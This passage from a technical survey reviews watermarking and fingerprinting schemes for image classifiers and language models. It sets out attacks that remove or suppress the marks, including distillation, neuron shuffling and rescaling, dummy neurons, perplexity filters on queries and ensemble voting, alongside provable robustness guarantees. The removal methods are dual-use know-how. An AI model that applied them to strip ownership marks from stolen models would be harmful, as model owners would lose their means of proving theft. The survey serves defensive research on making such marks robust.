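Training a new model worked best. The most efficient version was transfer learning, in which the attacker starts with a public network trained on other pictures and trains it further on the stolen model's answers. Ten of the eleven schemes put the mark in the model itself, and transfer learning removed all ten of these marks on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The eleventh scheme, DAWN, changes some of the answers the owner's server sends out, so a thief who takes the weights does not take the mark. The combined attack that removed all eleven marks on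 both datasets was transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains on a blend of the stolen model's answer and equal probabilities for every class.

The new network does not contain the marked weights and may not have a layer of the shape the key requires. It learns from answers to ordinary pictures, so its training data may not include the trigger images. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transfer learning works better than training from scratch against some marks because the new network keeps simple visual features it learned elsewhere and replaces features that may have contained the mark.

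Distillation, the most effective generic attack, makes little use of the weights because it needs only the model's answers. Wang and Kerschbaum accept that a watermark in the weights cannot protect against distillation, but they see a use for such watermarks where limits on queries or computing power make distillation impractical. A thief who has the weights faces no query limit, and the owner cannot watch for suspicious queries.

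The attacker does need pictures and processor time.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the stolen model | 94.2% | 75.5% |
| Time to train from scratch | About 1 hour | About 100 hours |
| Time for transfer learning | About 25 minutes | About 23 hours |
| Rented processor time for transfer learning | Under 20 cents | About $10 |
| Unlabelled pictures needed | About 5,000 | At least 500,000 |

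In the main tests of these attacks, Lukas and colleagues gave the attacker all of the owner's training pictures, but not the labels. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which they gave the attacker fewer pictures. The attacks also needed pictures that resembled the originals. When the attacker used a large collection of unrelated photographs instead, almost all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the copy was too inaccurate to be useful.

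### Rearranging a network without changing its answers

In 2022 a different kind of attack appeared that needed no pictures and no training. It uses the fact that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons and one output:

output = 2 × max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) + 4 × max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

Each neuron has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Suppose the owner lists the incoming weights in the order (3, −1, 1, 2) and reads a two-bit message with the key rows (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). As in the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, a weighted sum of zero or more gives a 1. The sums are 1 and 5, so the message is 11.

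Swapping the neurons reorders the list but doesn't change the output, since addition gives the same total in either order. The thief can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. The two changes cancel because max(0, 4z) = 4 × max(0, z).

| Version | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output when both inputs are 1 | Keyed sums | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
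| Original | 3, −1, 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 16 | 1, 5 | 11 |
| Neurons swapped | 1, 2, 3, −1 | 4, 2 | 16 | 7, −5 | 10 |
| Second neuron rescaled | 3, −1, 4, 8 | 2, 1 | 16 | −2, 8 | 01 |

All three versions also match each other's output on every other input. A layer with 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so a random one almost certainly moves the weights out of the positions the key was made for.

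In *And Then There Were None*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022) applied shuffling and rescaling to every layer. They also reversed the signs of some weights and corrected for this in the normalisation step that follows. They tested nine schemes that the owner checks by reading the weights or activations. With all three changes, between 48 and 52 per cent of the message bits were wrong, the same as for an unrelated network. The networks performed exactly as before. The table shows the percentage of wrong bits for five of the schemes.

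| Scheme | What the owner reads | Rescaling | Shuffling | Sign changes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Signs of keyed sums | 46.9 | 54.4 | 66.3 | 50.6 |
| RIGA | Weights, through a small secret network | 44.2 | 33.7 | 52.0 | 49.8 |
| Greedy Residuals | Signs of averages of the largest weights | 2.7 | 47.7 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| Lottery Verification | Which connections remain after pruning | 0 | 48.4 | 0 | 48.4 |
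| DeepSigns | Average activations | 47.5 | 51.9 | 59.4 | 50.6 |

Shuffling damaged every scheme, but changing the size or sign of the weights did not, because some marks do not depend on those properties. Against the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, the combined attack succeeded when applied to fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons.

RIGA's result is surprising because its mark had withstood heavy fine-tuning. Its designers knew that the order of neurons is arbitrary, so they sorted the weights before passing them to the detector. But Yan and colleagues point out that the network used to extract the message still depends on the order.

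An owner who kept a copy of the marked model could try to undo the shuffling by matching each neuron to its closest counterpart. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made this harder by adding dummy neurons, which change the network's structure but not its output. In the example above, the thief could add two neurons that have the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions always cancel, but the owner's list now has eight weights instead of four and no longer fits the key.

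Eight of the nine schemes could not run on the enlarged networks. Yan and colleagues therefore gave the owner a simple repair that deletes the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer is the right size. Even with this repair, adding fewer than 5 per cent extra neurons pushed the error past the removal threshold in most cases. The extra neurons make the network slightly slower to run.

Yan and colleagues also wrote a program that finds and deletes the dummy neurons. It recovered the mark only if the owner had the original marked model for comparison. Most owners would have it, so the attack is less final than the error rates suggest. The attack defeats the published checks, but it may not defeat an owner who repairs the model first. The owner would have to choose the repair method in advance, because a dishonest owner could otherwise search the many possible neuron orders for one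 that made an innocent model pass.

Neither attack affects a trigger set, because the network still answers every input as it did before, including the triggers. The attacks don't affect GaussMark either, because its check uses the text a model writes.

### Marks designed to survive rearrangement

Since 2025, designers of language model watermarks have tried not to rely on the position of individual weights. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses quantities that stay the same when someone rearranges the model's weights.

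They take these from attention, the part of a language model that decides how strongly each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies two matrices of weights, W_Q and W_K. An adversary can disguise both by multiplying one by a matrix B and the other by its inverse, but the product does not change:

(W_Q B)(B⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The owner calculates a set of numbers that depend on this product, chooses 50 tokens, and slightly adjusts their embeddings so that a keyed combination of the embeddings and the attention values is close to zero.

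To check a suspect model, the owner repeats the calculation with the real key and with many random ones. A token passes if the real key's result ranks among, say, the 20 per cent closest to zero. The owner declares the mark present if at least 30 of the 50 tokens pass. An unmarked model should pass on about ten tokens and, if tokens pass independently, will pass on 30 or more less than once in a billion checks.

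Guo and colleagues tested the mark on three models with between 2 and 8 billion weights:

- **Pruning:** they detected nearly every mark after setting 10 per cent of the weights to zero. Above 30 per cent, the models lost so much accuracy that a thief would gain little.
- **Quantisation:** they detected every mark at 8 bits. At 4 bits the rate was still 100 per cent in all but one case, where it fell to 84.
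- **Fine-tuning:** after five passes through 100,000 examples, between 76 and 100 per cent of the tokens still ranked in the top fifth, depending on the model and settings. At 80 per cent, the check would recognise a genuine copy 99.96 per cent of the time.

They also list the mark as resistant to shuffling and rescaling, and EmMark as vulnerable to both. The algebra supports this for the attention product, but they report no measurements for these attacks or for dummy neurons. The algebra alone is not enough, because an adversary can also reorder the numbers that represent each token. The owner then has to restore the order before checking for the mark, by comparing the numbers with the original, unmarked ones. This requires a stored copy, as does an owner's repair after the attacks of Yan and colleagues.

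*SEAL*, also from 2025, ties its mark to facts that the model already predicts with high confidence, such as that the capital of France is Paris. For each bit, the owner picks one such fact and draws two random directions at right angles, one for 0 and the other for 1. The owner then edits the weights so that the model's internal representation of the fact's subject leans towards the direction for the bit's value, without changing the model's answer. To read the bit, the owner checks which direction the representation is closer to. An adversary who wants a useful model has to preserve the facts, and the designers expect this to preserve the mark.

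Researchers tested six language models with 7 to 14 billion weights against fine-tuning of existing weights, fine-tuning through small added matrices, distillation, 8-bit quantisation and merging with another model. The highest average error in any test was 0.95 per cent when the owner could read the weights and 4.10 per cent when the owner could see only the model's output scores.

These errors are small, but they matter because *SEAL* recommends accepting only a perfect match. The 0.95 per cent figure is for 128-bit messages, so an average copy had about one wrong bit. If errors were independent, only about 30 per cent of genuine copies would pass. The designers discuss error-correcting codes as a remedy. Tolerating up to eight wrong bits would also work, with a false-alarm rate still below one in 10²⁶ if the bits read from unmarked models are like fair coin tosses.

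Two of the tests were milder than their names suggest. The merging test averaged the marked model with a fine-tuned version of itself, so both sets of weights came from a marked model. The distillation test trained the marked model as the student of a different teacher, which is another kind of fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues had instead removed marks by training a new student on the marked model's outputs. Such a student would not inherit *SEAL*'s edited weights and might represent the same facts quite differently.

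None of the five attacks reordered the numbers in the model's internal representations, though a thief could do this throughout a language model without changing its answers. The secret directions would then no longer line up with the representations unless the owner restored the order. Reordering would not affect the version of the check that uses only output scores, since the scores would stay the same.

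Newer watermarks clearly survive ordinary handling, such as fine-tuning and quantisation, better than older ones. The evidence that they resist deliberate removal is weaker, because the published tests omit the distillation that succeeded in 2021 and do not directly measure the effect of the rearrangements that succeeded in 2022 and 2023.

### Could the thief train a new model instead?

Yan and colleagues argued in 2022 that a thief with data similar to the owner's might be able to train a model legally instead of removing the watermark from a stolen one. If so, many removal attacks would be pointless, because anyone able to carry them out would not need to steal a model.

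The objection is partly right for image classifiers. Lukas and colleagues report that transfer learning on ImageNet costs only $33 less than training from scratch, which is too small a saving to motivate stealing a model. The stolen model is mainly useful for labelling data. A person who labelled one picture every five seconds would need nearly 700 hours to label 500,000, while the stolen model can label them as part of the attack.

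Better public models have reduced the value of those labels. To show how little data an attacker may need, Lukas and colleagues cite researchers who trained networks on up to 300 million pictures and then adapted them to ImageNet with as few as ten labelled examples for each of its 1,000 classes. At the same pace, a person could label those 10,000 pictures in about 14 hours. But someone with access to a network like that already trained may have no use for the stolen model.

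The objection does not apply to rearranging neurons, which takes no data and only a few matrix multiplications. Yan and colleagues designed their attacks with this in mind. A thief who could not have trained the model can use them, but they work only against marks that the owner reads from the weights or activations.

It is also weak for fine-tuning a large language model. The heaviest test by Guo and colleagues used 100,000 examples, far too few to train a comparable model from scratch, and most thieves could not afford the computing power to do so. They could afford to fine-tune the stolen model, although the 2025 results suggest that fine-tuning alone will not remove the newer watermarks.

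Distillation falls in between. A thief could train an open-weight language model on the stolen model's answers, which is the closest equivalent to transfer learning. The thief gains little from the theft if the open model is already nearly as good. A much weaker model may need a very large number of answers to catch up, and may still fall short.

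## What changes when the adversary knows the scheme

A thief who learns which scheme the owner used to mark the stolen model still lacks the key, but knows what kind of mark to look for, such as the sign of a weighted sum or a wrong answer to an odd picture. The thief can also mark other models with the same scheme, using keys the thief chooses, and practise attacking them.

A thief who knows the scheme can practice removing watermarks from models they have marked themselves, because they hold the key to those models and can run the owner's check on them. With Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the thief could embed a message in a copy of the stolen network, try an attack and count how many bits it flipped. The same attack would probably damage the owner's message about as much, since both keys are random draws from the same distribution. A thief who doesn't know the scheme cannot measure progress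 this way.

### Stand-in triggers for image classifiers

Someone who knows how a scheme makes its triggers can make similar ones. In 2021 Lee and colleagues tried this on 55 marked networks, covering 11 schemes and five collections of pictures. They trained an autoencoder, a network that produces an altered version of a picture, to make the new triggers. These had to resemble the scheme's trigger images, and the stolen network had to give them a chosen label. For Adi and colleagues' scheme, the autoencoder started from abstract images collected from the internet. The adversary did not know which labels the owner had used, so the researchers repeated the process for every class, which took 3 to 12 minutes per class.

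The adversary then fine-tuned the stolen network to give random answers to the stand-ins, hoping it would also stop responding to the real triggers. The table shows the share of the owner's triggers that still worked afterwards, alongside the share that still worked after fine-tuning by an adversary who did not know the scheme.

| Trigger images | Pictures the network classifies | Scheme unknown | Scheme known |
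|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures unrelated to the task | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.3% |
| Ordinary pictures with added noise | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 3.8% |
| Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 54% |
| Ordinary pictures with added text | Traffic signs | 0.4% | 54.0% |

Knowing the scheme helped only when the autoencoder could produce convincing imitations. It imitated noise well but was poor at adding text, and on text the informed attack did much worse than the uninformed one. An evaluator therefore has to try both kinds of attack. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026), a study of text watermarks, does this by scoring each watermark on the most damaging attack, adapted or not.

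Lee and colleagues also trained new networks on the stolen network's answers, with the stand-ins mixed in. They report that this attack broke all 11 schemes when an owner needed 80 per cent of the triggers to work. When 10 per cent was enough, the informed attack defeated only 18 of the 55 networks, compared with 16 for the uninformed one.

The 80 per cent requirement is very strict. After the informed attack on Adi and colleagues' scheme, 27 of the 100 triggers still worked on CIFAR-10. An unmarked network with ten classes would match that many random labels by chance only about once in 800,000 tries, so the owner would still have good evidence. The study shows that an attacker who knows the scheme can seriously damage a trigger set, but the watermarks it counted as broken were often only weakened.

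Stand-ins can work because a network trained on a trigger also responds to many similar inputs. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these inputs approximate keys and tries to eliminate them. Its trigger is a small patch of random pixels. It also trains the network on noisy versions of the patch with the correct labels, so that the network learns to respond only to the patch itself.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that try to reconstruct a trigger from the network. The extra training raised the share of triggers that survived from between 3 and 8 per cent to about 98 per cent. A narrow response cannot fully explain this, because ISSBA, an older scheme, tolerated almost as little noise in its triggers as SEW, yet one of the attacks left only 4 per cent of ISSBA's triggers working.

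The only test against an adversary who understands SEW is also fairly weak. This adversary adds noise to every incoming picture to spoil the exact patch. The noise cut the share of working triggers from 100 to 15 per cent, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from 93 to 63 per cent. Qiu and colleagues did not test an adversary who first practises on networks marked with SEW.

### Four weaknesses in language-model fingerprints

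Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes for language models, eight of which train the fingerprint into the model. Their adversary hosts the stolen model and knows the scheme but not the secret fingerprints. The researchers used chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. In most tests, they gave each model 16 or 128 fingerprints.

An attack's success rate is the percentage of fingerprint queries that fail the owner's check. Four tests measure how useful the model remains, covering instruction-following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. The researchers ran these tests on models without fingerprints so that any damage from the fingerprint itself would not distort the results.

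The attacks exploit four weaknesses. To illustrate them, suppose an owner has trained a model to answer the secret question "What does a baker carry on Sundays?" with "lantern".

Many owners check for an exact reply. If the keyword is "lantern", a host can make the model fail this check by blocking its most probable first word, so that it answers "A basket". But the model may instead answer "He carries a lantern", and an owner who searches the whole reply will still find the keyword. Against one scheme, the simplest attack defeated 80 per cent of checks on the start of the reply but only 38 per cent of checks for the keyword anywhere. More elaborate attacks compare several possible replies, find the word they have in common and suppress it throughout.

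An ordinary question usually has several plausible answers, and the model might give the best one a probability of 40 per cent. Training on a fixed fingerprint can push the probability of the fingerprint response, such as "lantern", close to 100 per cent. A host can therefore choose to interfere only when one word is unusually probable, leaving most ordinary replies unchanged. The owner can't solve this just by training the fingerprint less, because weakly learned fingerprints are more likely to disappear when someone fine-tunes the model.

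**Unnatural queries.** Some schemes use a search program to find a query that produces the desired reply. The result may be a jumble of word fragments from several languages, nothing like a question about bakers. A host can detect it with a small language model by calculating the log-perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is on average:

−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

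Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the small model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. If every token in a normal question has a probability of 1 in 20, the score is 3.0, and if every token in the jumble has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it is 9.2. The host refuses any input that scores above a cut-off, and few real users notice.

**Statistical traces.** DSWatermark trains the model to favour certain words on a chosen topic, such as health, rather than to give a fixed reply like "lantern". The favoured words depend on the word before. If the model follows "and" with "butter" more often than a similar model does, in many different sentences, "butter" is probably on the secret list for "and". The host can learn such lists and suppress the words on them. The attack works partly because the bias spreads beyond the chosen topic. About 35 per cent of texts the model wrote from unrelated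 prompts showed a statistically significant trace.

The table gives the main success rates and the results when the owner also accepted a match later in the reply or tried several phrasings.

| Scheme | Weaknesses | Headline success | Success against a looser check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprints | All four | 100% | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Verbatim, overconfident, statistical | 100% | 100% |
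| Implicit Fingerprints | Verbatim, overconfident | 100% | 100% |
| Chain&Hash | Verbatim, overconfident | 100% | 95% |
| FPEdit | Verbatim | 100% | About 90% |
| EditMF | Verbatim | 94% | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama |
| MergePrint | Verbatim, overconfident, unnatural | 100% | No help, as the host refuses the query |
| ProFLingo | Unnatural | 100% | No help, as the host refuses the query |
| RoFL | Unnatural | 100% | No help, as the host refuses the query |
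| DSWatermark | Statistical | 65% | Uses no word matching |

Most of these attacks reduced the model's performance by less than 10 per cent, and filtering out unnatural queries reduced it by almost nothing. Nasery and colleagues did not test models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

An attack that succeeds less than 100 per cent of the time may not be enough for the host, because an owner can send many queries. EditMF teaches the model invented facts, such as the hero of a novel that doesn't exist. If the owner checks 16 of these fingerprints and the attack succeeds on 70 per cent of them, about five checks would still return the invented name, which an unrelated model would be very unlikely to produce even once.

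The same applies to DSWatermark. After the attack, about 35% of replies still carried a trace that should appear by chance in only 1%. Nasery and colleagues point out that an owner could combine evidence from several queries, though this might help the host identify the topic and block it. The owner must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, so *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* counts each repeated sequence of words only once.

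That paper also found a serious drawback in DSWatermark's design. With French as the secret domain, accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64 to 61 per cent, but the perplexity of French stories rose from 4.6 to 28.3. At half strength, the mark still more than doubled the perplexity, and at a quarter strength it was too weak to detect reliably. The proposed remedy is to favour secret words only when the model already scores them nearly as high as its first choice, and to collect evidence over many replies. The tests cover routine changes such as quantisation and fine-tuning, but not a host who tries to learn the lists.

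### Designing fingerprints for an informed host

Nasery and colleagues recommend that fingerprint queries look like ordinary questions and that the replies not stand out in the model's probabilities. They also advise against relying on exact, memorised replies, and say that discovering one fingerprint should not help a host find the others.

*ForgetMark* (2026) follows part of this advice. It trains the model to make certain answers to natural questions less likely, and the owner checks for that drop in probability instead of a fixed reply. A host may be able to make this check harder by not reporting probabilities. By contrast, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looks for fingerprints in models that nobody has marked. It recognised most of the altered copies among nearly 700 variants of five models, with few false alarms. But its queries end in a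 string produced by the same kind of search as ProFLingo's and RoFL's, so a host might be able to filter them out too.

Keeping the exact test questions secret may not help much if they are all alike. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a dishonest host who passes off a weak model as a stronger one. The host knows how users check the model and what kind of questions they ask, but not the exact questions.

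In their simplified analysis of a single layer, the host fine-tunes the weak model with an update of rank r, which can change the layer's response in at most r independent directions. With the best such update, the average squared difference from the strong model is no more than

‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

‖R‖ measures the difference between the two models' weights, and the λs, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much the questions vary in each direction. If the questions vary in only ten directions, an update of rank ten can match the strong model on all of them. Here the host is imitating a fingerprint rather than hiding one, but the result suggests that owners need questions that are varied as well as secret.

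### Removal and suppression

Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can remove the mark permanently. The attacks by Nasery and colleagues leave the stolen file unchanged, so the fingerprints still work if the owner obtains the file and runs it without the host's filters. Anyone who copies the file from the host also copies the fingerprints.

Suppression can still protect the host in practice, because an owner who learns nothing from queries may never persuade a court to order an inspection. However, the host must keep the filters running as long as the service operates, and even a brief failure of one filter may expose the model.

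Image classifiers have the same problem. Lee and colleagues built a filter that tries to reconstruct each picture with an autoencoder trained on ordinary ones. It reconstructs trigger images badly, so the host can recognise them and return a random label. For 38 of the 55 networks, the filter correctly told triggers from ordinary pictures at least 85 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. It worked less well against a scheme that takes its triggers from the same source as the ordinary pictures.

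A host with several language models can also let them vote. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), each model answers the question and then chooses the least surprising of the other models' answers. The service returns the answer with the most votes. A fingerprint reply such as "lantern" usually loses because the other models assign it a low probability. The host doesn't have to recognise the secret question, but it does need other models good enough to answer ordinary users, which Nasery and colleagues assume it lacks.

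### A watermark tested with its scheme disclosed

Some recent designers assume from the start that the adversary knows the scheme. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) is one of the more thorough examples. It presents WoE, a watermark for mixture-of-experts language models. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

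A secret seed chooses a quarter of the model's vocabulary as a "green list", and three experts in different layers. The owner trains those experts to make green tokens more likely. To check a text, the owner runs it through a stored copy of the marked model, finds the positions where the secret experts were active and counts the green tokens that follow. The test statistic compares that count, H, with what the clean model would have produced:

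Z = (H − Σμ) / √(Σμ(1 − μ))

At each of these positions, μ is the clean model's total probability for green tokens. Suppose a text has 108 such positions and μ is 0.25 at each. The clean model would produce 27 green tokens on average, so a text with 45 has a Z of 4.

The owner sets the threshold using human writing and text from three unmarked models, so that about 1 per cent of the texts from each source are falsely flagged. Across eight models, the check detected an average of 92.5 per cent of marked texts about 300 tokens long. The mark reduced accuracy on standard tests by 0.4 percentage points and raised the text's perplexity by 14 per cent.

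The adversary has all the marked weights and knows how WoE chooses its experts, but has neither the seed nor the clean checkpoint. Te Lintelo and colleagues ran their attacks on the models OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The table shows the percentage of texts the owner could still recognise.

| Attack | OLMoE | DeepSeek | Cost to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 91.6 | None |
| Disable half of the possible experts | 61.8 | 55.2 | 1.8 points of accuracy on both |
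| Disable three-quarters of them | 43.4 | 34.8 | 3.5 and 3.8 points |
| Disable all of them | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.3 and 6.0 points |
| Fine-tune for 1,000 steps | 60.4 | 65.5 | Computing time |
| Quantise to 4 bits | 89.5 | 86.4 | 1.1 and 1.4 points |
| Train another model on its answers | 79.2 | 81.1 | 2.4 and 3.1 points |
| Paraphrase every text | 34.9 | 57.0 | A second language model |

Before trying to disable experts, the researchers set two conditions for removal. The owner had to recognise fewer than half of the texts, and the attack could lower accuracy by no more than ordinary fine-tuning did (1.1 points for OLMoE and 1.3 for DeepSeek). No attempt met both conditions.

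They also looked for signs that could reveal the secret experts, such as unusual weights or a consistent push towards the same words. OLMoE has 104 possible experts. An adversary who disabled them in order of suspicion would reach the first secret one after 17 attempts at best and all three after 66, compared with averages of about 26 and 79 in a random order. Since the researchers tried three ways of ranking the experts, the small improvement could easily be luck.

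Training another model on the marked model's answers (distillation) did not remove the mark, although it had removed most marks from image classifiers. WoE affects ordinary text, so the new model learns to favour green tokens as it learns to write. Paraphrasing weakened the mark far more, but this is suppression, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The paraphrasing model, Qwen2.5-7B, uses about five times as many weights for each token as OLMoE, so a thief who already had Qwen might not have needed OLMoE. An owner with many texts from one source could also test them together, since about 35 in 100 paraphrased OLMoE texts still exceeded the threshold, compared with roughly one in 100 innocent texts.

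WoE's secrecy depends heavily on the adversary not knowing the green list. The scheme's rules allow only about 40,000 possible sets of three secret experts in OLMoE, equivalent to a key of about 15 bits. An adversary could try them all by computer, but couldn't tell which guess was right without the green list. WoE uses the same list at every position, whereas DSWatermark uses a different one for each preceding word. WoE's list may therefore be easier to learn by comparing the stolen model with a similar one, as Nasery and colleagues did with DSWatermark. Te Lintelo and colleagues do not report trying this on WoE.

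They also don't report an adversary who practises on copies marked with other seeds, which could show what a marked expert looks like. Their fine-tuning test trains the whole model on ordinary text and does not concentrate on the experts that might be marked. They test each attack separately, though a thief could fine-tune the model and then paraphrase its output. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are also the two smallest of the eight models, and the search for the secret experts covered only one seed for each.

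## What can be guaranteed against an adversary who holds the weights

An experiment can show only that a watermark survives the attacks someone tried. A proof can cover every possible change to the weights, including changes nobody has thought of yet, but only under assumptions about the kind of mark, the size of the change or what the adversary knows.

### Marks that leave the function unchanged

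The most general result is negative and comes from cryptography. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) studied obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it does the same job but is hard to understand. If an "indistinguishability" obfuscator rewrites two programs of the same length that compute the same function, no efficient test can tell which rewritten program came from which original.

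Barak and colleagues prove that if efficient obfuscators of this kind exist, an adversary can remove any watermark that leaves a program's function exactly unchanged. The argument has five steps:

1. The owner turns an unmarked program C into a marked program M, which gives the same output on every input.
2. Add useless instructions to C until it is as long as M.
3. Obfuscate both programs.
4. The owner's check should almost never find the mark in the obfuscated C, because C has nothing to do with the owner's key.
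5. If the check often found the mark in the obfuscated M, it would be a test that tells the two programs apart, which the obfuscator rules out. The check must therefore fail on M too.

The adversary only has to obfuscate M, since the other steps are part of the proof. The adversary doesn't need the key, the clean program or any knowledge of the scheme, and the obfuscated program computes exactly what the stolen one did.

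An owner can hide a message in the order of a layer's neurons without changing the network's answers. A thief who sorts the neurons by their first weight gets the same file from the marked network as from the unmarked one (barring ties), so no check can find the message. An obfuscator would likewise defeat every mark that leaves the network's function unchanged.

In 2001 nobody knew how to build an efficient obfuscator. Enterprise Times' *can a computer program be unintelligible yet still work* (2020) reported that three researchers had found a solution. But the definition allows the obfuscated program to be much longer than the original, provided the growth is polynomial, so an obfuscated language model could be far too slow to use. The theorem limits what an owner can prove without giving thieves a practical tool.

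The argument also fails at the first step if the mark changes the function, even slightly. If the owner changes a program's answer to one secret input, an obfuscator preserves that answer along with all the others, so the mark survives. Barak and colleagues suggest that obfuscation could help the owner by hiding the change. Trigger sets work similarly, and training a network to carry a message in its weights normally changes some of its answers too. The theorem does not directly cover these marks, but that doesn't make them safe.

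*Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015) uses this freedom to mark pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random. An adversary who has the marked program cannot produce an unmarked one that computes the function correctly on even a small fraction of inputs.

Neural networks are unlikely to allow such a strong guarantee. Nobody can efficiently learn a pseudorandom function from examples of its outputs, whereas a network's function was itself learned from examples. Barak and colleagues point out that an adversary who can learn a program's function by querying it can easily remove a mark by writing a new program that computes the same function. Distillation is an approximate version of this attack.

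### Guarantees within a fixed distance

A more modest aim is to prove that no small change to the weights removes the mark. Testing random changes is not enough to prove this. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a watermark in a text-to-image model and found that random changes noticeably weakened the mark only once they reached a size of 0.009. A change in the worst direction did so at 0.0003, 30 times smaller.

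Calculating the worst change exactly is feasible only for tiny networks. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, cite an earlier method that did this for a network with 150 hidden neurons. The calculation is hard partly because weights in successive layers multiply one another. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that a related question, whether a network stays safe for every setting of its weights within given ranges, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general solution.

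Bansal and colleagues avoid the exact calculation by changing the owner's check. The owner makes many copies of the suspect model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and measures what share of the trigger set each copy labels as arranged. The median of these shares is the score. Averaging over noise in this way is called randomised smoothing, and it leads to a simple guarantee:

median score at θ + δ ≥ the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the scores at θ, whenever ‖δ‖ < r

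Here θ is the marked weights, δ is the adversary's change to them, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The distance ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

When σ = 1 and r = 1, Φ(−1) is 0.159, so the owner looks for the score that 15.9 per cent of the noisy copies fall below. If that score is 51 per cent, every model within a distance of 1 has a median score of at least 51 per cent, because moving the centre of the noise by one standard deviation can raise the probability of a result from 15.9 per cent to at most 50 per cent.

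To make the mark survive the noise, Bansal and colleagues also added noise to the weights while training on the triggers, which doubled the computing time. They then estimated the guarantees from 10,000 noisy copies. The table gives the guaranteed share of triggers that still work when the triggers are pictures with added text.

| Distance | CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1.2 | Handwritten digits, σ = 1 |
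|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 100% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 74% | 0% |

More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 89.3 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with 86.0 per cent for the marked network at σ = 1 and 84.2 per cent at σ = 1.2.

A distance of 1 is small for a ResNet-18. Spread evenly over the network's 11 million weights, it changes each one by about 0.0003. In the first pass through the data, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 moved the weights by 2.85 with small training steps and by 19.9 with larger ones. An adversary would therefore leave the guaranteed region after about a third of a pass with the small steps, or about a twentieth with the larger ones.

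Bansal and colleagues argue that their distances are nevertheless substantial. Within a distance of 1.8, they found changes that cut the network's accuracy to 8.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. They conclude that a guarantee beyond 1.8 would be meaningless because it would have to cover ruined models. But fine-tuned models lie well beyond 1.8 and still work, so a guarantee based on distance alone covers useless models in some directions and misses useful ones in others.

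The watermark often survived beyond what was guaranteed. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the smoothed check still recognised every trigger, but the owner needs the suspect model's weights to run it. An ordinary check by query recognised only about 10 per cent of triggers after the same fine-tuning, the rate expected by chance. Distillation with an added penalty on the weights reduced the smoothed check's score to zero on all three datasets tested.

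This guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy, because the inequality holds for every change to the weights below the stated distance, even if the adversary knows the noise level, the triggers and their labels. Knowing the triggers helps outside that distance, where the adversary can train the network to change its outputs on them. An adversary who has a clean checkpoint can use it instead of removing the watermark. The guarantee implies only that this checkpoint lies outside the protected region.

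Qi and colleagues extend smoothing from small classifiers to text-to-image models. They add more noise to the layers that fine-tuning tends to change most, aiming to enlarge the protected region where the mark is most vulnerable. The guarantee still covers only bounded changes, and a trusted authority must obtain the suspect's weights to run the check.

### A guarantee based on what the adversary doesn't know

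In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) get a much larger protected distance by assuming that the adversary is uncertain about the clean model. They add a random number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε to each token's output bias. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the watermark key.

To check a suspect model, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect's, multiplies each difference by the matching entry in Δ and adds up the products. For an unmodified copy with n tokens, the total is about nε². The owner declares the mark present if the total exceeds a set fraction of that figure and the suspect's biases are close enough to the marked ones.

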